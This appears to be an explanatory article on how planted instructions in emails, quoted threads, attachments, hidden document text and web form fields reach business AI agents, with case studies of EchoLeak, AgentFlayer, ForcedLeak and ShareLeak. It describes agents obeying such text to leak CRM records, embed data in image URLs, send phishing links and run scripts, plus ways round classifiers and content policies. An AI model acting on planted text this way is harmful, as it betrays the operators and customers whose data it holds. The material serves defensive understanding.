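# How Untrusted Emails, Attachments and Form Entries Reach Business AI Agents

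## What is an AI intake workflow, and why can a document give it orders?

An intake workflow is the steps a business takes to receive, read, sort and act on material from outside, such as a customer's email, the older messages quoted beneath it, an attached invoice or a web form entry. In an AI intake workflow, an AI agent does some of the reading that people used to do. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can look things up, send messages or change records as well as write text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also requires an agent to keep track of earlier turns and carry out plans over several steps. But even a model that only reads each new email and files it in the right folder has the weakness that worries security researchers.

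Text inside the incoming material can steer the agent, sometimes because an outsider put it there on purpose. A planted instruction is text that someone puts into outside material to make an AI system that reads it do something its operator did not ask for. Indirect prompt injection is the attack in which such an instruction reaches the model through content it processes rather than through its user. Text can also steer the agent when nobody means any harm. For example, an agent reading a thread in June may follow an instruction that was valid in March but no longer applies.

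### One message, from inbox to action

A firm that manages rental flats might receive an email from a plumber saying he has fixed the boiler at number 14, with his invoice attached.

The mail server accepts the message, checks it for spam and viruses and passes it on. Ordinary software, with no AI in it, then copies the body of the email, usually any earlier messages quoted below, and the PDF's text layer, which is the file's machine-readable text and can differ from what a person sees on the page. Another program assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces its next output, whoever wrote it. Here the context starts with the firm's standing instructions, called the system prompt, which are to match each invoice to a property, record it and pass anything above £500 to a manager. The text copied from the plumber's email and PDF comes next.

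The model then might write a sentence for a colleague to read, or a tool call, which is a short structured line that names a tool and fills in its fields (record an invoice, property 14, £180). The surrounding software, not the model, accesses the accounts. It reads the line, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and has the model continue, repeating these steps until the job is done. So the plumber's text is in the context every time the model produces the line that determines what the software does next.

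The firm can't tell an intake agent to treat everything in its mail as information only, because the agent's job includes dealing with requests, such as the plumber's request for payment. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, by two NVIDIA researchers, Kariyappa and Suh (2026), gives the example of an email that asks when a company's next model will come out. The company's system prompt forbids sharing project details with outsiders. If the user asks the agent to summarise new mail, the agent only has to report the question. If the user asks it to respond to new mail, the question becomes a request, and a direct answer would break the company's rule. "A message is not inherently an instruction or data," they write. Which one it is depends on the agent's task at the time.

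### One stream of text, with labels

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The system prompt, the user's request, the plumber's email and the results of earlier tool calls all reach the model in one sequence of tokens. Developers add labels to mark where each part begins and what kind of source it came from. These labels help, but they are also tokens in the sequence, and any token can influence what the model generates next, whatever its label.

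Developers address this by training the model to rank its sources, and they call the ranking an instruction hierarchy. In Kariyappa and Suh's version, the system prompt outranks the user, the user outranks earlier conversation, and tool output, which includes any email the agent fetches with an inbox tool, comes last. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) says the model should follow a lower-ranked source only where it does not conflict with a higher one. This takes training because rules written into a prompt are "neither stable nor guaranteed" against hostile text, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026). The same paper says models also learn the ranking from ordinary training data, because the replies in that data almost always obey the system message.

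Either way, the model learns the ranking from examples. This creates an often strong tendency to follow it, but no guarantee that the model will do so for the next email. Kariyappa and Suh showed this tendency weakening in a deliberately simple test. They told Gemma-4-31B-IT, a Google model, to answer only in English, inserted some harmless chat, and then asked for a reply in French. The model kept to the English rule 61.7% of the time after one exchange of chat, but never after eight. Yet when they asked the same model whether the instructions conflicted, it identified the conflict almost every time.

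This artificial task tests a conflict between an operator's instruction and a user's, and involves no email. The same model did far better on conflicts over safety rules. In the broader tests too, though, more text between the two instructions generally meant more failures, and long quoted threads are common in business email.

One explanation for such failures is that models don't reliably keep track of who is speaking. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different labels, such as system, user and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. But when they tested it on text whose style and label conflicted, its output matched the style, so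 text that sounded like a user was classified as user text even when it was labelled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Many current models do ignore crude planted instructions, and the standard ones in Ye and colleagues' agent tests mostly failed. They think models resist largely because they recognise familiar attacks, and much less because they know where the text came from. If so, unfamiliar wording should fool them more easily. Some of the evidence for this is the indirect finding that determined human testers still fool models that score almost perfectly on standard safety tests.

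*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reports a small study of presenting untrusted text to the model as if a tool had returned it, so that the text gets the lowest rank. There was no sign that this worked with current models, and it often made things worse. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that the tool label indicates both where text came from and how far to trust it, but many real tools return text that deserves a fair amount of trust. Different training might fix this.

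### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. An attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into a field such as the name box of a web form. Carelessly written software pastes the fragment into its own query, and the database runs it. In his blog post *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both stem from mixing trusted and untrusted text.

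The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, says it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never have the complete fix that SQL injection has. A database engine treats commands and stored values as different kinds of thing, so engineers can keep them apart. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the customer's text separately, and the engine never runs that text as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such division because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training a model to rank its sources, or marking some passages as data, adds a distinction on top of a technology that doesn't have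 one.

David C suggests that engineers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with authority that someone without that authority tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can normally fix such a program, but he argues that they can't fully fix a language model. He concludes that a business should plan for the remaining risk, and that a language model may be the wrong tool if the business can't tolerate it.

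Willison would agree with much of this, and he too writes that nobody yet knows how to prevent the attack with complete reliability. He uses the comparison with SQL injection to explain the cause, while David C fears that people will assume the same fix works. David C's worry seems more practical for a business buying an agent, because a manager who hears the comparison will reasonably expect a patch.

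Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user, typing into the chat box. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined attacks in which someone else plants instructions in text the model reads, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for them. They argued that retrieval, which means searching stored documents and placing the best matches in the model's context, blurs the line between data and instructions. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on their own test applications, and described how an assistant might read an email containing instructions, look up private data and send it out.

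### Forgery, malware and poisoned data

Indirect prompt injection is easy to confuse with three other problems. Suppose a would-be tenant sends the same letting firm a payslip.

If the tenant has changed the salary on the payslip from £2,100 to £3,100, that is forgery. The agent reads the new figure correctly, as a person would, but a call to the employer shows that it is false. If the tenant has instead added a line addressed to whatever AI system reads the file, that is a planted instruction. Every number on the payslip may be genuine, in which case the call reveals nothing wrong. One file can contain both, for example a false salary and an instruction to skip the check.

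Malware is code. A malicious PDF attacks a flaw in the software that opens it, whether or not a person or a model reads the words. Virus scanners look for such code, but a planted instruction can be a sentence of ordinary English, which leaves a conventional scanner with nothing to match. CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) argues that security teams would never let a program download every file it found with little or no malware detection, yet AI tools take in text in much that way. CrowdStrike sells a product that detects prompt injections, so it has an interest in the point, but the point is fair. Greshake and colleagues noted that an email assistant could spread a planted instruction from inbox to inbox, much as a computer worm spreads, although the message contains only text and works only because a model processes it.

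An attacker who corrupts training data acts earlier and elsewhere, tampering with the text a developer uses to train a model. The damage ends up in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It can then affect every business that uses the model, and deleting a document from the firm's inbox doesn't remove it. The tenant can't do this by sending a payslip unless somebody later trains a model on incoming payslips. Greshake and colleagues observed that, compared with earlier attacks that build hidden behaviour into a model, planting an instruction takes less technical skill, costs less, and requires almost no control over the model or knowledge of it.

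Strictly, "data poisoning" means tampering with training data. Businesses often use it for planted instructions too, and for plain corruption of the documents and records that an agent reads, because "data" suggests a training set to a machine-learning researcher but means the files to an office manager. Technical writers also use the term loosely. Greshake and colleagues wrote of "poisoning the input data" when they meant planting prompts in documents that a model would later retrieve. CrowdStrike defines indirect prompt injection as putting malicious information into "data sources". Chu classes attacks hidden in training data or weights separately, but still uses "memory poisoning" for a bad document that reaches an agent's stored memory.

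The loose usage does some harm because different parties are responsible for the two problems. A supplier's assurance that its training data is clean doesn't cover the documents a firm will receive later.

### What theft requires, and what a wrong decision requires

Data theft is the harm that gets the most attention, and it needs several things at once. Willison's "lethal trifecta" names three:

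- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

That last step is called exfiltration, which means getting confidential data out of an organisation without permission. An email assistant meets all three conditions by design. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which receives a spam message containing instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The spam is the outside text, the inbox is the private data, and the tool for sending mail is the way out. Willison points out that loading an image from a web address, or offering the user a link to click, can also pass information to whoever runs that address. Such cases are fairly common. One example is EchoLeak,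 a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025.

This sort of theft fails if any one of the three conditions is removed. An agent with no way to send data out can still be unsafe, though people have perhaps been encouraged to think otherwise. OpenAI has a ChatGPT setting that addresses the third condition by limiting the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still affect ChatGPT's behaviour and cause an incorrect answer.

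Meta drew up a wider list. Its second condition covers sensitive systems as well as private data, and its third covers agents that can "change state", such as by altering a record or a booking, as well as those that can communicate externally. Under Meta's rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of the three. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the change and conceded that his own trifecta covers only the theft of data. But Meta lists misinformation in the agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes" that its rule isn't sufficient to prevent. That ranking may be fair for a personal assistant, but a business whose agent scores applicants or summarises claims acts on the agent's response.

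In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV that instructs the model to approve it, and gets the interview. This attack requires only text from outside and an agent whose output a person or program acts on. The model doesn't need access to confidential files, and no data has to leave the company.

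*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler version, in which the attacker is a seller who can write only the text about its own product. The researchers had GPT-5 advise simulated users choosing among three options, across 144 combinations of task, user profile and difficulty. They ran each combination with neutral seller text and again with text that told the assistant to favour the seller's option, connect it with what the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The facts about the products stayed the same. The simulated users accepted the seller's option more often when the text included these instructions, in all 18 pairings of software environment and user model. The average rise was 77.4 percentage points in one environment, and 47.0 and 33.7 in the other two.

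Language models played all the users, so these figures don't estimate how real customers would behave. The seller's option also always met the user's basic requirements. For an intake workflow, the important part is the route. The assistant used private information about the user, with permission, but the seller never saw any of it, so a monitor watching for leaks would have found none.

Text in a document can also change a record in the same way, by influencing a tool call instead of a score or recommendation. If text in an invoice leads the letting firm's agent to overwrite the plumber's bank details, the next payment goes to the wrong account, even though the agent has disclosed no secrets and sent no message outside the firm. David C advises designers to judge such an agent by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

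## How do emails and attachments get into an agent's context?

A business's own software copies outsiders' text into its agent's context, so the business needs to know, for each place where text can enter, who can write there and what makes the agent read it. The letting firm whose agent handles the plumber's invoice has at least six such places, not counting any forms on its website.

### Six ways in

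Anyone who knows the firm's email address can send it a message with any text in the body. Some agents read each message as it arrives, so the sender decides when the agent runs and can try again as often as they like. Others read a message only when an employee asks for something like a summary of the day's mail, or when a search returns it.

Below the new message there is usually a quoted thread. Several people may have written it, and the latest sender can change any of it, because a mail program treats quoted text as ordinary editable text. If the plumber's reply quotes the manager approving a £900 repair, the agent can't tell from that email alone whether she ever wrote it. It would have to find her original in the firm's sent mail. The agent normally reads the thread whenever it reads the body. (Quoted text can also be perfectly genuine but out of date, which is a separate problem.)

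The signature is easy to forget because people stop reading before they reach it. The sender writes it, or the sender's employer adds it automatically, sometimes with a marketing banner or a legal notice. It usually reaches the agent along with the message, since nothing in an email reliably marks where one ends and the other begins. Many legal notices include an instruction to delete the message if it was received by mistake, which an agent that can delete mail has to handle sensibly every day.

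The person who sends an attachment often didn't write it. The plumber might attach an invoice from his parts supplier, who might have made it from a downloaded template. The agent opens the file either because the workflow processes every attachment on arrival, as the letting firm's does, or because an employee asks about it.

Many workflows then save a copy to a shared drive, perhaps in a folder for number 14 that also holds the firm's own tenancy agreements and inspection reports. The drive may list the employee or program that saved the file as its owner. When someone asks weeks later what work the boiler has had, the agent searches the folder and finds the plumber's file, which now looks like an internal document. Anyone with permission to edit the folder, including contractors the firm has invited, can also add or change files there.

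Finally, an employee can paste an email into a chatbot or upload the file. Both bypass any checks in the mail system, and pasting can also give the outsider's words more authority. An email that the agent fetches itself has the lowest rank in Kariyappa and Suh's hierarchy, but the same email pasted into the chat box becomes part of the user's message. The model then has to infer from the wording which part the employee wrote.

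### Text that only the software reads

An employee who checks a document before giving it to an agent looks at the page, but the agent often gets only the text layer. Software that extracts this text typically keeps the characters and discards their colour and size, so white words on a white background and words too small to read come out as ordinary text.

Some text never appears on the page. A Word file can contain comments, passages formatted as hidden, and deleted sentences that Word still stores because somebody was tracking changes. Most files also carry metadata, such as a title, an author and keywords. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters that can sit between ordinary letters. An email often contains both a plain and a formatted version of its body, and the recipient's mail program normally displays only the formatted one. Some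 extraction programs drop comments and metadata while others pass on everything, so a firm has to test its own.

Web pages can also contain text that an agent reads but a person doesn't see. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for testing browsing agents. It inserts instructions into a page as HTML comments, which browsers don't display, or as text styled to be invisible. Agents that take in the raw HTML read both. Formatted emails also use HTML, so the same thing can presumably happen in a mailbox, though the tool is for web pages and the paper doesn't report how often agents obeyed. The tool can also work an instruction into a plausible, visible paragraph. An attacker has little need to hide instructions in an email if the agent reads it and no employee opens it.

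A scanned invoice is a picture of a page, often with a text layer that the scanning software added, and the two can differ. The picture might show £180 while the text layer has £1,800. Models that accept images can read text too faint for a person to notice. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park shows an image that looks blank but contains words that GPT-4o can extract. He also found that ChatGPT could read, and act on, text formatted as hidden in a Word file.

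In another test, Park uploaded a Word file with a name suggesting an actor's CV to Pandora, an agent that Trend Micro built for experiments. After a suitably worded request from the user, Pandora ran code from the file and sent sensitive data to an outside server. The test shows that text in an uploaded file can reach an agent's tools. It is weaker evidence about commercial products with tighter limits, because Trend Micro had deliberately given Pandora unrestricted code execution and internet access.

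The mismatch can also cause trouble without an attack. If a bookkeeper has stamped PAID across a scanned invoice, an agent that reads only the text layer may miss the stamp and pay again. Hidden text also doesn't prove bad intent. Marketing emails commonly contain a hidden line that appears as the inbox preview, and good web pages include image descriptions that software can read aloud to blind people.

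In an example from July 2026, Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, added a sentence in white text to an online midterm question about the Industrial Revolution. It asked for the word "Madagascar" somewhere in the answer where it made no sense. According to TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026), 32 of the 35 students across two classes handed in answers affected by the hidden text. The original source is Gibson's own TikTok video, which SuperTalk's *Alcorn State professor uses hidden method to catch 32 students using AI* dates to 20 July. Fisher (2026), in *University professor catches 31 out of 35 students using AI on midterm*, corrects the count to 31, based on a follow-up video. One student had successfully contested her grade because she saw the sentence in dark mode, where white text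 is visible, and took it for part of the question.

This wasn't a controlled experiment, and 31 out of 35 isn't an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many students pasted the question into a chatbot or how often the chatbots ignored the sentence. Dagens' *Professor’s secret AI trap catches 32 students* points out that the answers don't reveal which chatbot the students used, and that no outsider has checked the original files. The students also pasted the sentence in as part of their own request, so there was little to mark it as untrusted. Still, it's hard to think of another reason for so many essays on the Industrial Revolution to mention Madagascar. White text evidently survives copying and pasting, and most of these students don't seem to have read the chatbot's answer.

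### What forwarding does to provenance

Provenance is the record of who wrote a piece of text, when, and how it arrived. Forwarding an email damages that record. Suppose a plumber emails the lettings manager, who forwards the message to the invoice agent and adds "please process". The agent receives a message from the manager, with the plumber's words under a few lines giving his name and the date. The manager's mail program adds those lines as ordinary text, so anyone who forwards an email can edit them. An outsider can also type a fake forwarded message and put a director's name at the top.

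Mail servers check senders mainly with three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC. With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending domain attaches a digital signature, which shows that the signed parts of the message haven't changed since. DMARC compares the domains verified by SPF and DKIM with the one in the sender address that the recipient sees, and lets that domain's owner say how receiving servers should handle messages that fail.

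When the manager forwards the plumber's email, these checks apply to the letting firm's own domain, and the message should pass. A pass confirms which domain sent the latest message, but not who first wrote the forwarded text or whether acting on it is a good idea. Fraudulent mail can also pass without being forwarded, because a fraudster can buy a domain and set up all three standards correctly. Mail from a hacked account at a real supplier will usually pass too.

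A rule that the agent should trust mail from colleagues fails whenever a colleague forwards someone else's message, and people tend to forward the messages they want somebody to act on. Attaching the original email as a file preserves more of the record, including the headers that show its route. But this helps only if the agent's software reads those headers, and most people press Forward instead of attaching the file.

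### Waiting for the right question

With retrieval, a message can affect the agent long after it arrives. The plumber's email might reach the mailbox in March and enter the agent's context in June, when someone asks which contractors have keys to number 14.

Retrieval systems commonly use an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system makes a list for each stored message in advance. When an employee asks a question, it makes a list for the question too and scores each message by cosine similarity, a number from −1 to 1 that is higher the more closely two lists point in the same direction. The few best matches then go into the context. If the system fetches five, a planted message *x* gets in for a question *q* only when

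sim(*q*, *x*) > sim(*q*, *d*₅)

where *d*₅ is the genuine message with the fifth-highest score. An attacker who can't see the mailbox doesn't know what score that is.

Much earlier research did not test whether a search would retrieve the planted text. Researchers put the text straight into the context, or had the user ask about the latest email and made sure that email was the malicious one. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on 11 public document collections, ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one planted text and checked whether it appeared among the first five results.

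An instruction on its own never came up in retrieval. When researchers added a few words that an automated search had tuned to the expected question, the text came up almost every time in most collections. In harder collections, a slightly longer addition typically raised the rate above 80%. The tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question with a commercial embedding model.

The size of the collection made no visible difference. Planted text was less likely to be retrieved when many genuine documents closely matched the question, because they raised the score it had to beat. This suggests that a subject with only a couple of relevant emails is easier to hijack than one with many.

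Chang and colleagues then tested email. They took one user's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public set of the energy company's emails, and had a model generate ten questions that the user might ask. An agent running on GPT-4o or its smaller version could search the mail, look up contacts, send messages and run code. The agent retrieved the tuned emails nearly every time, even though it often reworded the question before searching. But it also retrieved emails that merely contained the expected question every time in three of the four tasks given to a single agent. Getting an email retrieved therefore seems fairly easy when the agent is searching one person's mailbox.

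Once the planted text was in the context, how often the agent followed it depended heavily on the instruction. With the tuned emails, the GPT-4o agent sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92% to 98% of attempts, but ran a planted script in only 2% to 4%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures aren't a guide to how often current models follow such instructions.

GPT-4o ran the script more often when the researchers divided the work among several agents. It did so in 72% to 80% of attempts, copying out private security keys. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent responsible for running code trusted a script from a "teammate" and never saw the email it came from. If so, one agent can make an outsider's words look trustworthy to another. But the researchers had also adapted the planted text for this test, so some of the increase may come from the new wording.

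An attacker in this position has to guess roughly what somebody will ask. Knowing which embedding model the firm uses also helps, because text tuned for one model sometimes did badly on another, with a retrieval rate of only 10% in one pairing. Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search. Some systems also use keyword search, or a second model to reorder the results, which the researchers acknowledge could weaken the attack.

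### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what can happen when retrieved mail shares a context with confidential files. The security startup Aim Security discovered the flaw and describes it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can send email to the people who do, and in this case any sender's address would work. In general terms, the attack went like this:

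1. An outsider sends an employee a long email that touches on several common office subjects. Microsoft screens for planted instructions with a classifier, a model trained to recognise them, but the classifier misses this one.
2. The email waits in the mailbox. When the employee asks Copilot about one of those subjects, the search retrieves part of the email and places it in the context alongside internal material.
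3. The planted instruction leads the model to pick out the most sensitive information it can find there and write it into a web address in its answer.
4. Copilot is supposed to remove outside links from its answers, and its page loads images only from approved addresses. The researchers found a gap in each protection. The employee's browser requests the address by itself, as it would for any image, and the request carries the information to the attacker.
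5. The answer leaves out any reference to the email, so the employee has no obvious reason to suspect it.

Goldman (2025), in *Fortune*, described EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee must still ask Copilot a question that happens to retrieve the email. Ravia reports that the attack worked for various topics but gives no success rate. Willison (2025) called the data theft an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

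Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation". An email from outside the company should not be able to direct the model to the company's internal information, but Copilot had put both in the same context. He adds that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim was developing a product to block such attacks, so it had a reason to stress how new the problem was. Microsoft also treated the flaw as serious, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

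Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, records that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers didn't have to install anything. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, so this was a demonstration by researchers, with no known theft. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a product in real use, which seems a bit strong because only the researchers are known to have done it.

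Reddy and Gujral describe how Microsoft stripped certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content. They also mention reports of new options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. The second change looks more fundamental because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it also stops Copilot from answering questions about any customer emails it can't read.

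Reddy and Gujral's proposals include labelling text from outside senders so that the model can treat it as having no authority. To label text correctly, the software must know where it originally came from. If the software goes by the sender's address, it will label the manager's forwarded copy of the plumber's email as internal.

### A customer service agent that replied to an attacker

With EchoLeak, the attacker had to wait for an employee to ask a question, but many business agents start work as soon as an email arrives. In July 2025, the security company Zenity published *AgentFlayer*, a test of one such agent on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. Microsoft had published a video of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built on the platform, to show what the platform could do. Zenity built and attacked a simplified replica of that agent.

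Any email to the replica's inbox triggered it. It was meant to look up the customer and pass the request to the right member of staff. It had a file listing the employee responsible for each account, a connection to customer records in Salesforce, and a tool for sending email. In an earlier round of the test, the researchers had emailed the agent and got it to send them the names of its knowledge sources and tools.

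They then sent an email with a planted instruction to return the contents of the file. A few seconds later, the whole file arrived in the attacker's inbox. The file held only about ten rows, but Zenity estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. They sent another email directing the agent to use its Salesforce tool, and the agent replied with dozens of full customer records, as many as would fit in one message. Zenity overstates this result in a heading that refers to the company's "entire CRM", or whole customer database.

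No employee took part in the attack. The agent could already send email to an outside address, so the researchers didn't need a trick with images to get the data out. Like EchoLeak, this was a demonstration by researchers. It showed that a design Microsoft had presented as an example was unsafe on Microsoft's platform at the time. Because the researchers attacked Zenity's own replica, it doesn't show that McKinsey's agent ever leaked anything.

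Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March and issued a fix on 24 April without explaining it. It rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity an $8,000 reward. Zenity's tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added or improved a classifier that blocks planted instructions before they reach the agent. The original test emails no longer worked, but Zenity expects differently worded ones to work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, a commentary whose author admits to an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, agrees that the fix stops this attack but leaves room for others.

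Zenity's main advice is to specify exactly which addresses can trigger an agent. That could work well for an agent that deals only with known suppliers, but a customer service inbox has to accept mail from strangers. Even with a strict list, an employee whose address is on it can forward a stranger's email to the agent.

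## How does a web form field become an instruction?

A firm can limit who may email its agent, but a public web form has to accept text from anybody. The visitor needs no account, and the entry has no sending domain for a mail server to check. The text usually goes into the firm's customer database first, and the agent reads it there, perhaps weeks later.

### From enquiry to customer record

Suppose the letting firm's website has an enquiry form with boxes for a name, an email address, a phone number and a message. After a visitor presses Send, this happens:

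1. The browser sends the entries to the firm's web server. The server may check that the email address contains an @ and that the visitor has filled in every required box. It doesn't check what the message means.
2. The server saves the entries as a new record in the firm's customer relationship management (CRM) system, which is its database of customers and possible customers. Sales software calls a possible customer a "lead".
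3. The record stays there until an employee asks the agent something like which of this week's enquiries to call first. Some firms instead have the agent run whenever a new record appears.
4. The agent looks up the records with its CRM tool, and the software adds them to the context, messages included.
5. If one message contains a planted instruction and the model follows it, the resulting tool calls run with the employee's permissions, or with those of a system account that the agent uses.

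The agent may be able to open every record in a database that the visitor can't access. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* points out that planted text can lie dormant until an employee makes a routine query, so the visitor doesn't need to time the attack. An agent that processes every new enquiry will also read the visitor's, whatever its subject, which avoids the retrieval problem that Chang and colleagues studied.

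By the time the agent reads the message, little shows that a stranger wrote it. The message sits in a record that the firm's software created, under a column heading that the firm chose, next to notes that staff typed. Those notes often contain real instructions, such as "call after 6pm" or "don't offer her a ground-floor flat", and a useful agent should follow them. But the agent fetches the whole record with one tool, so the stranger's message and the staff notes arrive under the same label. Giving that label the lowest level of trust only partly solves the problem, because the firm wants the agent to trust much of what its customer database returns.

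If the enquirer becomes a tenant, the software might copy the message into a tenancy record as background information, which can make its origin even harder to trace. The copy may keep a field that gives the source as "website", but this helps only if the workflow uses the field, for example to restrict what the agent can do while it reads that record.

Dataconomy (2025) describes one of the attacks below as the AI era's equivalent of cross-site scripting. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker types program code into a comment box and the website saves it. When an administrator later views the comment, their browser runs the code with the administrator's login. Developers prevent this by converting certain characters so that the browser displays the code instead of running it. Instructions typed into a form reach an AI agent by a similar route, but no conversion of characters makes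 an English sentence harmless to a language model.

### ForcedLeak

Salesforce sells CRM software and Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents that work with it. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns form entries on a company's website into leads. On 28 July 2025, Noma Security reported to Salesforce that an outsider could use such a form to steal customer data through Agentforce. Noma named the attack ForcedLeak.

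The attacker puts the instruction in the form's Description field, which is meant for comments. This field accepts 42,000 characters, according to Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. That is roughly 7,000 English words, far more than a sales enquiry needs. The other fields can look normal, as in an example from the data-security company Varonis (2025), where the hostile description appears with an ordinary name and email address.

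The text in the description has no effect until an employee asks the agent to process the lead, which is a normal request. The agent then does what the employee asked and also follows the text. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it queries the CRM for sensitive information about leads. Willison's *ForcedLeak* (2025) reproduces a version of the text that instructs the agent to collect the email addresses of the company's leads and add them to the web address of an image in its answer. According to Dataconomy, Noma also tested whether the agent would answer requests unrelated to its job, and blamed the attack partly on "overly permissive AI model behavior".

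As with EchoLeak, the data leaves when the employee's browser tries to load the image. Salesforce guarded against this with a content security policy, which limits the browser to loading images and other material from a list of approved places. But the list still included a domain whose registration had expired. An attacker could buy that domain for as little as $5, and the browser would then send the data there because the policy allowed it.

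Ravia, who described EchoLeak for Aim Security, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of the same attack. That seems right about the theft itself, but the form makes the attack a little easier because the attacker doesn't need an employee's email address and can expect somebody to process the entry.

Salesforce took back the expired domain and began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses, so that Agentforce agents could no longer send output anywhere else. *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025) dates the patches to 8 September, six weeks after Noma's report, and the attack was public by 25 September. The published accounts describe a demonstration by researchers and report no actual theft.

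In its alert to customers, Salesforce called the list a protection for data "after a successful prompt injection". The company had blocked one way for data to leave, but it didn't claim that its agents would now ignore instructions in a Description field. The patch also didn't remove anything from customers' databases, so an instruction planted in August 2025 could still be in a record that an agent reads today. For that reason, The Hacker News passes on advice to search existing leads for suspicious entries.

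ForcedLeak has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, raised from an initial 9.1, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Dataconomy attributes the score to Noma itself, so it may not be comparable to the lower score Microsoft gave the next flaw.

### ShareLeak

On 15 April 2026, a new company called Capsule Security published two more attacks that begin with a form. It also announced $7 million in funding for a product that checks an agent's actions before they run. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) presents the attacks as "proof points" for that product. Capsule had an interest in making the attacks sound alarming, but Microsoft confirmed the one that involved its software.

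That attack, ShareLeak, affected agents made with Copilot Studio, the Microsoft platform Zenity had used to build its replica of McKinsey's customer service agent. The form was in SharePoint, which companies use for shared files, lists and internal websites. An outsider could type into its comment field, and submitting the form could start the agent without an employee doing anything.

VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio joined the comment directly to the agent's system instructions. Capsule's comment imitated a system message, and the model treated it as one. This is worse than ForcedLeak, where the planted text came from a database record and a well-trained model might have given it low priority. Copilot Studio placed a stranger's words beside the highest-priority text in the context, so even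 a model that followed the order of priority perfectly could have obeyed them.

The agent then looked up customer data in SharePoint lists, including names, addresses and phone numbers, and emailed it to the attacker through Outlook, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Companies often run data loss prevention software to detect and block confidential information being sent out. In Capsule's test, that software did not react because the agent had sent the email with a tool it was allowed to use.

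Reports disagree about whether ShareLeak still worked after Microsoft patched it. VentureBeat's headline suggests it did, and Claw Times says the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration". The article under VentureBeat's headline instead describes Capsule's testing, in which Microsoft's existing safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious but the data was still exfiltrated. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* likewise says the built-in check flagged the attack but did not block what the agent did next.

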